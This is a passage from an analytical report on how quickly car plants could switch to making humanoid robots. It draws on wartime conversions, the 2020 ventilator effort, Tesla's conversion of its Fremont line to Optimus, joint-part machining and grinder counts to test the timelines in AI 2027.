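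| Wartime case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Time to grow 60-fold | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 48 months | 10 months |
| US tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 33 months | 7 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 76 months | 15 months |
| US synthetic rubber | About 1 | 4.65 | 32 months | 6 months |

*AI 2027* allows four to six months, so even at five times wartime speed only the fastest cases come close. The scenario includes robots of all kinds, some of them simpler and presumably easier to make, so it may start from a higher base than 200,000. But growing five times faster than in wartime is an extreme assumption. American tank output doubled every five and a half months during the war. At five times that rate, output would double about every five weeks, and the supply of every part that was already scarce would have to double as quickly.

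The averages also combine very different growth rates. American factories built 331 tanks in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. Output rose 12-fold in the first year, sixfold in the second and only 18 percent in the third, an average of 4.47-fold a year. Early growth was so fast partly because the country had started with almost no tank industry. Growth then slowed partly because the Army needed fewer tanks. The plants could have built 7,705 a month but never built more than about 4,000. With unlimited demand, output might have kept growing quickly for longer.

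Some wartime delays would matter less to a superintelligence. *The Production Record* cites a study that found the time needed to recruit managers and turn them into working teams was one of the main limits on aircraft production. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. An AI that could manage thousands of people at once would make the shortage of management teams much less of a limit.

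Politics also slowed mobilisation. Aircraft purchases nearly stopped in the summer of 1940 while Congress debated profits and taxes, and no car company wanted to give up car sales unless its rivals did too. *AI 2027* assumes keen factory owners and a helpful government, so it can reasonably leave out such delays. But avoiding them wouldn't shorten the table's times for new plants, which start after the companies had agreed to build.

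Machinery deliveries would be harder to speed up. Special machine tools took six to 12 months to arrive during the war, and they would have to arrive in about five to ten weeks for conversions to go five times faster.

### Ventilators in 2020

When Covid-19 caused fears of a ventilator shortage in the spring of 2020, GM and Ford both started making ventilators within weeks, though neither had made them before. GM worked with Ventec, a small ventilator maker in Washington state. They announced the partnership on 20 March and shipped the first ventilators in mid-April from a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. By the end of August they had completed a government order for 30,000.

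Ford and GE Healthcare built ventilators at a car-parts plant a few miles from Willow Run. They announced the project on 30 March and started production about three weeks later. They had hoped to build 50,000 ventilators by 4 July, but completed the order at the end of August, five months after the announcement.

GM and Ford both used existing ventilator designs, which saved them most of the development and testing that a new medical device would have needed. GM built a simpler version of a ventilator that Ventec already sold, and Ford built one that GE had licensed from Airon, a small company in Florida. Airon's design ran on air pressure and needed no electricity, which made it easier to build.

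GM and Ford also avoided most of the work of converting a car plant. Ventilators are small enough to assemble by hand at a bench, so the companies could use parts plants and leave their presses, body shops and paint shops unchanged. The project is good evidence that car companies can organise suppliers and train workers quickly. It is much weaker evidence of how fast they could make hundreds of thousands of heavy machines with precision joints, since the two orders together were for only 80,000 ventilators.

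### Arms and AI servers

Weak car sales have recently led European companies to consider making weapons in car plants. In March 2025 the head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall said that Volkswagen's plant in Osnabrück would be well suited to military production. Volkswagen planned to keep building cars there until 2027, so no conversion began straight away. Rheinmetall also planned to move two of its own car-parts plants, in Berlin and Neuss, mainly to military work. Its existing weapon designs and military customers give it an advantage over a car company entering the arms business.

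The former GM plant in Lordstown, Ohio, has taken a much less direct path to a new product. GM stopped making cars there in 2019 and sold the plant to Lordstown Motors, a start-up that planned to build electric pickups. Foxconn bought the plant in 2022, and Lordstown Motors went bankrupt the next year after building only a few dozen trucks. In August 2025 Foxconn sold the plant and said it would make AI data-centre equipment there with the Japanese investor SoftBank.

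Failed business plans account for most of the six years between GM's last car and that plan, so the gap isn't a useful estimate of conversion time. Lordstown shows that a car plant can be valuable for its floor space and power supply even if the new owner has no use for its car-making equipment. A robot maker might value one for the same reason.

### Why some switches were faster

The ventilator makers had a finished design, and most of the equipment they needed was cheap or already available. The truck makers of 1942 were making something close to their usual product. Ford had neither advantage at Willow Run, where it was making an enormous aircraft with more than 300,000 rivets while the Army kept changing the design.

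Starting early also helped. Before the war, the American government gave some companies small "educational orders", which paid them to study a weapon and try out ways of making it. Winchester estimated that one of these orders let it begin full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner, according to Wanek. A similar order could pay a car company to build a few hundred robots on a pilot line while its main line still made cars.

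A car company would have the best chance of switching quickly if it copied a robot already in production elsewhere. Switching would be harder for the plants in *AI 2027*, because superintelligences design new robots for them that are better and cheaper than existing ones. These robots might be simpler to build, but nobody would have mass-produced them before, and frequent design improvements could delay production, as they did at Willow Run.

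## Which car-plant skills and machines can make robot joints?

Car makers and their suppliers can already make most of a humanoid's frame, battery and power electronics. They could also make its motors, bearings and simpler gears on adapted lines. They would need mostly new machines to make strain wave reducers and planetary roller screws, which move many of the joints. Car assembly plants have almost none of the equipment needed to make joints, so the plants worth converting are those that make gearboxes, steering and bearings.

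### Sorting the parts

People who expect fast conversions sometimes argue that cars and humanoids contain the same kinds of parts: batteries, chips, motors, sensors and wiring. This is largely true by weight. Aluminium alloys and a tough plastic called PEEK make up 56 percent of a humanoid's mass, according to Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* (2026), a preview of a paid market report.

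Car plants' existing skills cover much less of a robot's cost than of its weight. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, while the structure and the battery account for 5 to 10 percent each. Shulman and Todd use weight to convert cars into an equivalent number of robots, so their estimates mostly reflect the materials that are easiest for car plants to handle.

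| Equipment needed | Robot parts | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing automotive lines | Castings, battery cells, power electronics, cameras, fixed wiring | New shapes, battery packs and safety tests |
| Adapted lines | Motors, planetary gears, bearings, position sensors, cables that cross joints | Smaller sizes, tighter tolerances, longer flexing life |
| Mostly new equipment | Strain wave and cycloidal reducers, planetary roller screws, hand actuators, torque sensors | Fine gear cutting, precision grinding, calibration |

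Some parts, such as motors, are hard to classify. McKinsey puts motors and standard bearings in its lowest-risk group because factories already make them in huge numbers. But large robot joints often use frameless motors, which have no housing, so the manufacturer has to align the motor precisely inside the joint. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026) lists this integration work among the main drawbacks of frameless motors.

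Sources also disagree about batteries. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) describes car batteries as directly transferable, whereas Humanoid.guide says that humanoids need discharge rates of 20 to 50C, compared with 3 to 5C for electric cars. A battery discharging at 1C is empty in an hour, and at 20C in three minutes. Current humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, so the higher rates can only apply to short bursts, such as jumping or recovering from a stumble. Car makers could probably supply the cells, but someone would have to design a new pack.

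The problem with cables is easy to underestimate. According to Humanoid.guide, a humanoid's cables have to survive more than 10 million bends, which no car cable has to do. The elbow in the earlier durability example would reach 10 million bends in about a year.

### A strain wave reducer

A strain wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive, has three main parts. The wave generator is an oval disc inside a thin ball bearing. It fits into the flexspline, a flexible steel cup with teeth around the outside. The cup sits within the circular spline, a rigid ring with teeth on the inside, usually two more than the cup has.

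The oval disc stretches the cup so that its teeth mesh with the ring only at two opposite points. When the motor turns the disc, those two points travel around the ring. After one full turn, the cup has moved back by two teeth. The reduction ratio is

*i* = *N*f / (*N*c − *N*f)

where *N*f is the number of teeth on the cup and *N*c the number on the ring. With 200 and 202 teeth, the ratio is 100, so a motor running at 3,000 turns a minute moves the joint at 30. The torque rises almost a hundredfold, minus friction. A planetary gearbox needs two or more stages to reach that ratio.

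The cup is the hardest part to make, because its wall is less than a millimetre thick and bends when a machine grips it. EMAG's *Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers* sets out the process:

1. A lathe cuts the cup roughly to shape from high-strength steel.
2. A furnace hardens it, liquid nitrogen freezes it, and a second, cooler heating makes it less brittle.
3. A lathe corrects the distortion from the heat, and a hot oil bath relieves the remaining stress.
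4. A honing machine smooths the inside, which has to be almost perfectly round for the next step.
5. A hydraulic clamp expands evenly inside the cup while a rotating cutter, called a hob, cuts the teeth.
6. Workers or machines remove the burrs and clean the cup.

The finished cup can wobble by at most 5 micrometres as it turns, less than a tenth of the width of a human hair, and the clamp that holds it by at most 3 to 5 micrometres. A gear-cutting machine from a car plant might have enough power but not hold the cup steadily enough.

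### A planetary roller screw

A planetary roller screw is like a bolt and nut with several small threaded rollers between them. As the bolt turns, the rollers circle it like planets and push the nut along it. A ball screw is cheaper and uses balls instead of rollers. Rollers touch the threads over a larger area than balls do, so they can carry more weight in the same space.

Ignoring the rollers' own small losses in detail, the force is

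*F* = 2π*ηT* / *l*

where *T* is the motor's torque, *l* is the distance the screw moves in one turn, and *η* is its efficiency. A small motor with a torque of 1 newton-metre, a screw that moves 2 millimetres a turn and an efficiency of 80 percent would produce about 2,500 newtons, enough to lift 250 kilograms. This is why designers like these screws for legs.

Humanoids often use an inverted version, in which the rollers run inside a long nut. EMAG's *High-precision Machining of Internal Threads in Nuts and Shafts* gives the example of a nut 150 millimetres long with a hole only 20 millimetres wide. A lathe shapes the nut from both ends, and a furnace hardens it. Another machine then turns and grinds the outside to correct the distortion caused by hardening. Next, a separate machine bores the hole and cuts a rough thread. A thread grinder finishes the thread, with an error of less than 2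 micrometres from one turn to the next.

Cutting threads inside the nut is difficult mostly because the hole is long. A tool that reaches deep into it from one end bends and vibrates, so EMAG supports the tool at both ends. *Progress and key technologies in thread machining*, a review of four ways to cut these threads, also attributes poor quality and slow production to the nut's length.

The screw is easier to reach with tools but must be made just as precisely. The manufacturer turns a steel bar, drills out the middle to save weight, hardens it, grinds the outside in two operations and then grinds the thread. EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* gives tolerances of a few micrometres throughout.

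### How different is a car gear?

Car gears are already precise. Siemens quotes an expert at the gear-machine builder Gleason as saying that a typical gear now deviates from its ideal shape by 5 to 10 micrometres. That is within about a factor of two of the flexspline's tolerance, although the two figures measure different things. The bigger difference is that a car gear is thick, stiff steel, so a machine can grip it firmly without changing its shape. Its teeth are also several millimetres high, while those on a small flexspline can be well under one millimetre.

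Planetary gears for robots are much closer to car gears. EMAG's *Planetary Gearboxes Manufacturing of planetary gears for humanoid robots* describes turning a blank, cutting the teeth, hardening the gear, grinding the hole and faces, and finishing the teeth. Car gearbox plants follow nearly the same steps, so they could keep many of their machines and most of their skills, though they would need smaller cutters and clamps.

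Car plants are also very good at high-volume production. Beckhoff (2024) describes a machine that bevels the edges of a gear's teeth in 8 to 10 seconds and can handle up to a million gears a year. A precision grinder finishes only 6 to 8 wave generators a day, according to Humanoid.guide. This comparison exaggerates the gap because bevelling is a quicker, lighter job than grinding, but a joint factory clearly needs far more machines to ship the same number of parts.

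Some car suppliers already make roller screws for power steering and, increasingly, for electric brakes. This gives them a head start with the process, but a robot maker would have to compete with car makers for the output.

### Grinders for a million robots a year

The number of grinders a factory needs is

*G* = *Nkt* / *H*

where *N* is the number of robots a year, *k* is the number of parts in each robot, *t* is the grinding time per part in hours, and *H* is the hours a grinder works in a year. The table assumes a million robots and 6,000 hours. It uses 12 strain wave reducers a robot, the number that Denain and Rivière's estimates imply, and the 14 roller screws in Wuzhou Xinchun's factory plan.

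| Part | Per robot | Hours each | Grinders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave generators, 6–8 in a 24-hour day | 12 | 3–4 | 6,000–8,000 |
| Wave generators, 6–8 in an 8-hour shift | 12 | 1–1.3 | 2,000–2,700 |
| Planetary roller screws | 14 | About 1.25 | About 2,900 |

Humanoid.guide gives a grinder's output per day without specifying whether a day is an eight-hour shift or 24 hours, which makes a threefold difference to the rate. The eight-hour shift is more believable. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world already makes about 12 million strain wave reducers a year. If a day meant 24 hours, the makers would already need 6,000 to 8,000 grinders for this one part, which seems like a lot for such a small industry.

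A million robots a year would take roughly 8,400 to 14,400 grinders, including those for the bearings on Wuzhou's list. Adding wave generators raises the earlier estimate for the million a month in *AI 2027* from 77,000 grinders to between 100,000 and 170,000, if all the robots are humanoids of this kind. Better methods could reduce these numbers. For example, milling the oval shape before grinding it cuts a wave generator's machining time by 30 to 40 percent, according to EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots*. Humanoid.guide gives lead times of up to 14 months, somewhat longer than the wait implied by Klingelnberg's order backlog.

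### What today's suppliers could support

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number used in a typical humanoid. The result is the most humanoids that current suppliers could equip each year if they sold to no one else.

| Component | Humanoids a year | Basis, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | About 3 million made, 6 per robot |
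| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | About 2 million made, 4 per robot |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | About 12 million made |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | – |
| Precise position sensors | 1.25 million | – |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Servo motors | About 4.5 million | – |

These ceilings are rough estimates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers demand for robot components nearly impossible to estimate because there is no standard parts list and supply data are poor. Denain and Rivière themselves think public data probably understate the output of screws, sensors and motors.

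Planetary reducers have the lowest ceiling in the table, but they are also the kind that gearbox plants could most easily learn to make. McKinsey is more worried about strain wave reducers and roller screws, which come from a few specialised companies. If demand rose suddenly, planetary reducers might run short first, but roller screws might stay short for longest.

Denain and Rivière's robot has fairly simple hands and about 22 reducers. They say Tesla's latest Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, while McKinsey gives 50 for both hands together, plus 28 in the body. If Denain and Rivière's robot had hands like these, and every hand actuator needed its own reducer, it would need 72 reducers by McKinsey's count, about three times as many, or 122 by their own. If all 50 hand actuators in McKinsey's count used strain wave reducers, the ceiling for that type would fall from a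 million robots to under 200,000. Some hands use tendons or tiny screws instead, so the effect depends on the design. Finger reducers are also far smaller than those for other joints, so existing factories may not help much.

Reducer makers currently plan to roughly double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, is plausible if demand suddenly jumps. They point out that reducers don't need clean rooms, and that Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily and accepting low margins.

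A 10- to 30-fold increase over three years means multiplying output by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, which is within the range of wartime industries. But if suppliers spend the first year mostly building factories, they have to multiply output by 3.2 to 5.5 in each of the other two. The upper figure exceeds the growth rate of American tank or synthetic rubber production in the Second World War. McKinsey notes that customers take a long time to approve new reducer suppliers, and Roland Berger expects most of the smaller parts makers to need at least one to two years to move from testing to mass production.

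### Car suppliers enter the trade

Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, has moved furthest into making robot joints among the European suppliers. According to Hannover Messe's *Robots instead of cars*, it sells a planetary actuator that combines a motor, a two-stage gear, a position sensor and a controller, and describes it as ready for series production. According to the screw maker KGG's *The Application of Planetary Roller Screws in Humanoid Robots and Market Development*, Schaeffler also makes strain wave actuators and owns one of three companies that together hold over 70 percent of China's market for planetary roller screws.

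In January 2026 Schaeffler formed a partnership with the British robot maker Humanoid. In May the two agreed to put more than a thousand of Humanoid's wheeled robots to work in Schaeffler's factories by 2032, Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports. The first were due to start at two German sites in December 2026. Schaeffler will also supply Humanoid with actuators for five years, according to eWeek's *Schaeffler Eyes 1,000+ Humanoid Robots Across Global Factories by 2032*. In April, Schaeffler (2026) announced a partnership to supply planetary gearboxes to VinDynamics in Vietnam.

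The orders are still small. As of May 2026, Schaeffler was working with about 45 humanoid companies but had only five customer contracts, according to robot.tv's *Schaeffler sees humanoid robotics orders in three-digit million euros by 2030*. Table.Media's *Automotive suppliers* (2026) reports that Schaeffler expected its humanoid order backlog to reach the high hundreds of millions of euros by 2030. Even €900 million would equal about two weeks of its current sales, which dpa-AFX's *Schaeffler* (2026) gives as €5.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

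Roland Berger expects the body actuators of an advanced humanoid to cost about $4,000 in 2035. At that price, €900 million would buy actuators for roughly a quarter of a million robots, which is about a week of production at the rate described in *AI 2027*.

Other suppliers are at a similar or earlier stage:

| Company | Usual business | Move into humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Beite | Car parts, China | $260 million roller screw factory, announced in October 2024 |
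| Bosch | Car parts, Germany | Parts and motors for the robot maker Neura |
| Continental | Car parts, Germany | Due to manufacture for Mentee Robotics from 2027 |
| Hyundai Mobis | Car parts, South Korea | Component supply |
| Sanhua | Cooling parts, China | Early supplier of robot cooling |

The Beite figure comes from Holistic News' *The Great Game for a Small Screw*, and the rest come from McKinsey and Humanoid.guide. These companies have mostly announced partnerships and investments rather than numbers of actuators, so their announcements are better evidence of interest than of capacity.

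McKinsey attributes the caution to a standoff in which suppliers won't build dedicated lines until robot makers promise several years of large orders, and robot makers can't promise that until parts get cheaper. A rich buyer with unlimited demand, as in the AI scenarios, could end the standoff in a day by guaranteeing the orders, and suppliers would then start building lines they could have started years earlier.

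Much of the precision grinding capacity is in China, which is a further problem for American plants. Humanoid.guide estimates that the parts for an Optimus would cost $131,000 without Chinese suppliers, compared with $46,000 with them. A company expecting huge profits might pay the higher price, but the difference suggests that there is little spare capacity elsewhere.

### Designing around the shortage

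Strain wave reducers are among the scarcest parts, but a robot maker could replace those in the legs with a strong motor and a simple low-ratio planetary gear, a combination engineers call a quasi-direct drive. Bezold and colleagues say this design is already common in high-torque joints. Using it would let gearbox plants do more of the manufacturing.

A lower gear ratio also requires more torque from the motor. If a knee needs 100 newton-metres, the motor must supply 1 newton-metre through a 100:1 reducer or 10 through a 10:1 gear, ignoring friction. A motor's heat rises with the square of its torque, so the same motor would give off 100 times as much heat with the 10:1 gear. The designer has to fit a larger motor, which adds weight and uses more copper and magnets. China refines and processes about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, and McKinsey reports that a magnet shortage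 has already affected Optimus.

Cycloidal reducers, another alternative to strain wave reducers, use a wobbling disc instead of a flexible cup. McKinsey thinks they are easier to mass-produce, but Roland Berger expects the designs for humanoids to need one to three more years to mature. Ball screws could replace some roller screws, though they carry less weight for their size. Current ball screw output would support 2.5 million humanoids a year.

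Leaving parts out would probably help more. EMAG counts 14 large rotary joints in a typical humanoid, and a robot on wheels wouldn't need the six in the hips and knees. Replacing hands with simple grippers would eliminate most of the hand actuators. Denain and Rivière note that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that good software has already let simple grippers do very precise jobs. A superintelligence should be especially good at doing useful work with clumsy hardware.

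But cheap joints wear out faster. Bezold and colleagues found that low-cost motors and reducers can move a demonstration robot but aren't good enough for real work, and that high-quality ones cost up to ten times as much. Humanoid.guide estimates that humanoids run for 2,000 to 5,000 hours between failures, compared with at least 50,000 for mature industrial robots. A humanoid working 6,000 hours a year would therefore break down one to three times in that year.

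Denain and Rivière's ceilings cover only parts for new robots, but broken joints also need replacing. Roland Berger says advanced hands last less than a year in heavy use. A company with a million robots using such hands heavily would need over a million new pairs a year to keep them running.

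## What has Tesla's conversion of a car line to humanoid robots shown?

Tesla built its last Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and by October it was making humanoid robots in the same space. This was the first time a company had converted a car line to humanoid production. The changeover was quick, but production was still low in August, the latest month with an output figure. Tesla made several hundred robots a week that month, roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percent of the rate it designed the line for.

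The robot, Optimus, weighs about 70 kilograms, and Tesla wants its hands to be at least as dexterous as a person's. Tesla is building the third version at Fremont and plans to make a fourth at a new factory in Texas.

### From the last car to the first robot

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Tesla reports that it is installing the first Optimus lines |
| Late January 2026 | Musk announces the end of the Model S and Model X |
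| Early May 2026 | Last Model S and Model X |
| About late June 2026 | Crews finish removing the old line |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk expects Optimus production to start "soon" |
| 21 October 2026 | Tesla announces that production has started |
| Around the end of 2027 | First deliveries outside Tesla due |

Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla would stop making both cars in the second quarter to free the space, and Tesla planned to start its first robot line before the end of the year, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. The Taiwanese news site Taiwannet (2026) dates the announcement to January 2025, but that must be an error, because the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (2026) also dates it to 2026.

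Tesla took 46 days to remove the old line, judging by a company time-lapse video that Taiwannet describes. Crews took out the robot arms and conveyors, broke up the concrete pits and began laying steel reinforcement for a new floor. Ford's crews needed about as long to empty the Louisville plant.

It's unclear how long the installation took. Cailian Press reported on 2 July that crews had removed the old line and installed the new one in about four months, but only two months had passed since the old line's last car. The four months must be either a plan or a total that includes earlier work elsewhere. Tesla (2026) told analysts on 22 July that it was still building the line. In October, Musk said "the vast majority" of it was in place, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). The refit has therefore taken more than five months and may not be finished.

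Production started between those two announcements, two and a half to five and a half months after the last car. GM took almost 21 months to reach the same point at Factory Zero. Denain and Rivière estimate that retooling an American plant takes 6 to 10 months. Fremont supports that estimate better than their own example, Louisville, does, at least as an estimate of the shutdown.

But Tesla may not have reached the start of production in the strict sense, which requires a robot it can sell. Tesla described the October robots as the first it had built to volume-production standards, according to Yi (2026) of the Chinese business site Huxiu. The version it plans to sell must still pass stricter durability tests, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*.

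### What Tesla had done in advance

Tesla had been preparing for months before it stopped making the cars. It was installing Optimus lines in October 2025, according to Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!*. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) also describes lines "being installed", but says preparations for the first large-scale Optimus factory would begin only in the second quarter. Both statements can be true if Tesla first set up a smaller line in another part of the site. The car line was still in place that spring, so Tesla had to build its robots elsewhere.

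Cailian Press reports that Tesla bought the main line from Germany and added dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components. Given the usual lead times, Tesla almost certainly ordered much of this equipment before the last car left the plant.

Tesla lost little output by giving up the old line. In 2025 it made 53,900 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, about 3 percent of its total, and that figure includes Cybertrucks built in Texas. Fremont kept making the Model 3 and Model Y during the conversion, so Tesla still had cars to sell while it prepared to make robots.

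After at least half a year of preparation, Tesla took up to five and a half months to get from its last car to its first production robots. These two stages alone took longer than the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* allows for the entire conversion. Tesla expects to need another year or more to reach full production. Even if that goes to plan, full production will come at least two years after the first installations.

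### How many robots Tesla makes

The best output figures come from The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, which Lambert summarises. Tesla's design capacity of a million robots a year equals 20,000 a week for 50 weeks. In the table, "a few dozen" is counted as 24 to 60 robots and "several hundred" as 300 to 700.

| Period | Robots a week | Share of design rate |
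|---|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | A few dozen | 0.1–0.3% |
| August 2026 | Several hundred | 1.5–3.5% |
| Goal for the end of 2026 | Over 1,000 | Over 5% |
| Late 2027 at the earliest | About 20,000 | 100% |

Tesla itself has published much less. Its October report listed Fremont as an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). In early December, Musk said large-scale production could come around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). He again didn't say how many robots that meant, and Tesla's report still shows a dash where Optimus capacity would be (Hale's *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026). It's therefore unclear whether Tesla is on course for 1,000 robots a week by the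 end of December.

Output rose about tenfold between the spring and August, but from a base of only a few dozen. To get from 1,000 a week at the end of 2026 to 20,000 by late October 2027, Tesla would have to double output about every ten weeks, which would be exceptionally fast for a new product with thousands of new parts.

Musk's forecasts for Optimus have been too optimistic before. He predicted 5,000 robots in 2025, a target techyes thinks he probably missed. The Model 3 was also late. Musk now seems more cautious. He told analysts in July that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever had to scale, and he also warned that the early part of the ramp would be "quite flat and long".

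### Why the ramp is slow

Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, according to Cailian Press, so at full rate Tesla would need at least 200 million parts a week. Musk says the slowest of these will set the pace of production. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors, windscreens and body panels from companies that already made them. For Optimus, Musk said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has had to find suppliers and help them start, or make the parts itself.

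The hands are the hardest part. Tesla's executives said in October that most of the robot's mechanical and electrical design was stabilizing, but that the hands still had problems with custom gears, structure and long-term reliability, Yi reports. Gears that fit inside a finger have very small teeth, and the hands take most of the impacts when a robot works. Lambert describes the hands now coming off the line as fragile.

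Lambert also reports misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that can't maintain quality as their output rises. These problems make each other worse because small errors add up. If ten parts fit together in a row and each can be 0.05 millimetres out, the last part could be 0.5 millimetres out of place in the worst case, or typically about 0.16 millimetres if the errors are independent. A worker can nudge the part into position, but a machine may jam or force it. Tesla's managers want a continuous automated line, and The Information says the automated equipment is already causing problems, much as it did on the Model 3.

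Tesla is still changing the robot too. Finxter reports that Tesla expected the design to keep changing after production began, and Owens says Tesla is still working through different configurations. Tesla also plans to fit a new chip, the AI5, around April 2027, halfway through the steepest part of the planned production ramp. Some of these changes are unavoidable, because Tesla can't sell a robot whose hands break. But each change may require new tools, new tests or a different part from a supplier that has only just learned to make the current one.

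Money doesn't seem to be the main limit. Tesla had $44.7 billion in cash and investments at the end of March. According to Yi, it still cut its planned capital spending for 2026 in October, from over $25 billion to about $20 billion, without explaining which projects would get less.

Tesla may be looking for more control over its machinery. German registry records from November list a company with Tesla's name at the address of the machine-tool builder EMAG, according to EconoTimes. The records don't establish that Tesla owns EMAG. But EMAG is restructuring and seeking investors, so a deal is plausible, and it would resemble Tesla's earlier use of its own German automation company, Grohmann.

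### Few robots leave Tesla

Most of the robots stay at Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Lambert reports that those working in its factories are kept in supervised areas and do specific tasks that engineers have programmed. Musk told analysts in July that no humanoid could yet do general tasks without such programming, and that the robots in other companies' impressive videos were programmed or remote-controlled.

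Tesla plans to make 10,000 to 20,000 robots for its Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks and learn from their mistakes. At 500 a week, building them would take 20 to 40 weeks, so Tesla can use all the robots it makes well into 2027 without selling any.

Tesla has pushed deliveries of its Optimus robot to outside customers to late 2027 because of problems with hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. The first customers would use the robots for industrial work. Musk has told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

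This makes Fremont a slightly unfair test of how fast robot production can grow. Once the academy is full, Tesla has little reason to make 20,000 robots a week that can't do much. In the AI scenarios, much better software would make even clumsy robots worth building, so Tesla would presumably try to increase production faster, though it would still have to fix the robots' hands and wait for its suppliers.

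### Other robot factories

Tesla would build roughly 16,000 to 36,000 robots in a year at its August rate, or about one to two times the estimated world total for 2025. Production elsewhere has also grown since then.

The most useful comparison is Agility's RoboFab in Oregon, which was built specifically to make robots. Its estimated output is 1.5 to 5 percent of its target, almost the same share as Tesla's. A shortage of orders probably explains much of RoboFab's low output, whereas Tesla is its own customer. Still, designing the factory for robots was not enough to bring output close to the target.

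Figure, another American start-up, announced in March 2025 that the first line at its BotQ plant would be able to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. That is just over 1 percent of Fremont's design capacity. A smaller target may be more realistic while the design is still changing, because the company spends less on replacing equipment after each change.

Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, the maker of the Atlas humanoid, plans to build a new American factory for 30,000 robots a year by 2028. The Chinese carmaker XPeng said in late 2025 that it aimed to mass-produce its Iron humanoid by the end of 2026. Lambert reports that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems as Tesla, which suggests that Tesla's trouble with hands and durability isn't just due to poor management at Fremont.

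The largest Chinese makers got ahead without a car plant. Unitree reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, or a little over 100 a week on average, and AgiBot had built its 5,000th robot by December. Tesla's August rate was about three to seven times Unitree's 2025 average, but the Chinese companies were mostly selling their robots, while Tesla was keeping its own. Many of Unitree's models are also smaller and have much simpler hands or none at all, which avoids what is now Tesla's worst production problem, making complicated hands.

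### Did the car plant help?

Converting the Fremont car line probably saved Tesla several months compared with building a new factory. Tesla began building an Optimus factory in Texas at the end of March 2026. By September, that factory had most of its steel frame and crews were pouring the floors, according to Zhou (2026) in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*. Tesla hopes to start mass production there around the summer of 2027, Taiwannet reports, roughly 15 months after construction began. At Fremont, robots were coming off the new line within six months of the last car. This comparison overstates the time saved by conversion, because Tesla wants the Texas plant to make ten times as many robots.

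Most of that saving came from having a building with power, and a large empty warehouse might have worked just as well. Tesla spent 46 days removing the car-making equipment. Its car-parts suppliers were little help with the robots' joints and hands, but the chip and battery makers it already worked with were more useful.

Tesla's experienced staff were a more distinctive advantage. Lambert reports that Tesla moved workers and engineers from the Model S and Model X to Optimus, along with dozens more from the Model Y. They already knew how to start up a line and find its faults, while a company with only a warehouse would have had to hire and train people to do this. It's hard to estimate how many months this saves, but the experience matters most while production is ramping up, which is most of the work Tesla has left.

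What Tesla learns at Fremont should help in Texas, much as experience with the Model 3 helped in Shanghai. But Texas will make the fourth version of Optimus, and Musk plans to produce many more of its components in-house, including some of the circuit boards. Tesla will therefore have to learn to make another set of new parts, possibly before Fremont has reached its full production rate with the first set.

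## How much car-plant capacity is idle, and how many robots could it make?

Car makers could build about 40 million more cars a year if they ran their plants at 80 percent of maximum capacity, the level the industry usually considers healthy. Estimates of how many humanoids those plants could make instead range from about a million to 400 million a year. A reasonable middle figure is 36 million, about 70 times as many as today's reducer makers could supply with reducers. A shortage of buildings is therefore unlikely to hold up robot production.

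### What counts as capacity

A plant's capacity depends on how fast its line moves and how many hours it runs. Suppose a line can finish 60 cars an hour and the plant makes 200,000 a year. WardsAuto (2014) bases capacity on two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, 52 weeks a year, a schedule known as straight time. By that measure the plant could make about 250,000 cars a year, so it runs at 80 percent of capacity. With a third shift it could make about 374,000, and the same output would be 53 percent of capacity.

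S&P Global Mobility (2026) uses straight time to compare the older car makers. *Europe's Automotive Overcapacity Imperative* (Waas, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the consultancy BCG, uses maximum capacity. In *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization*, the Federal Reserve tries to measure the highest output a plant can sustain on a realistic schedule, allowing for normal downtime. China's official definition, in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026), is similar but measures output and capacity by value, so an expensive car counts for more than a cheap one.

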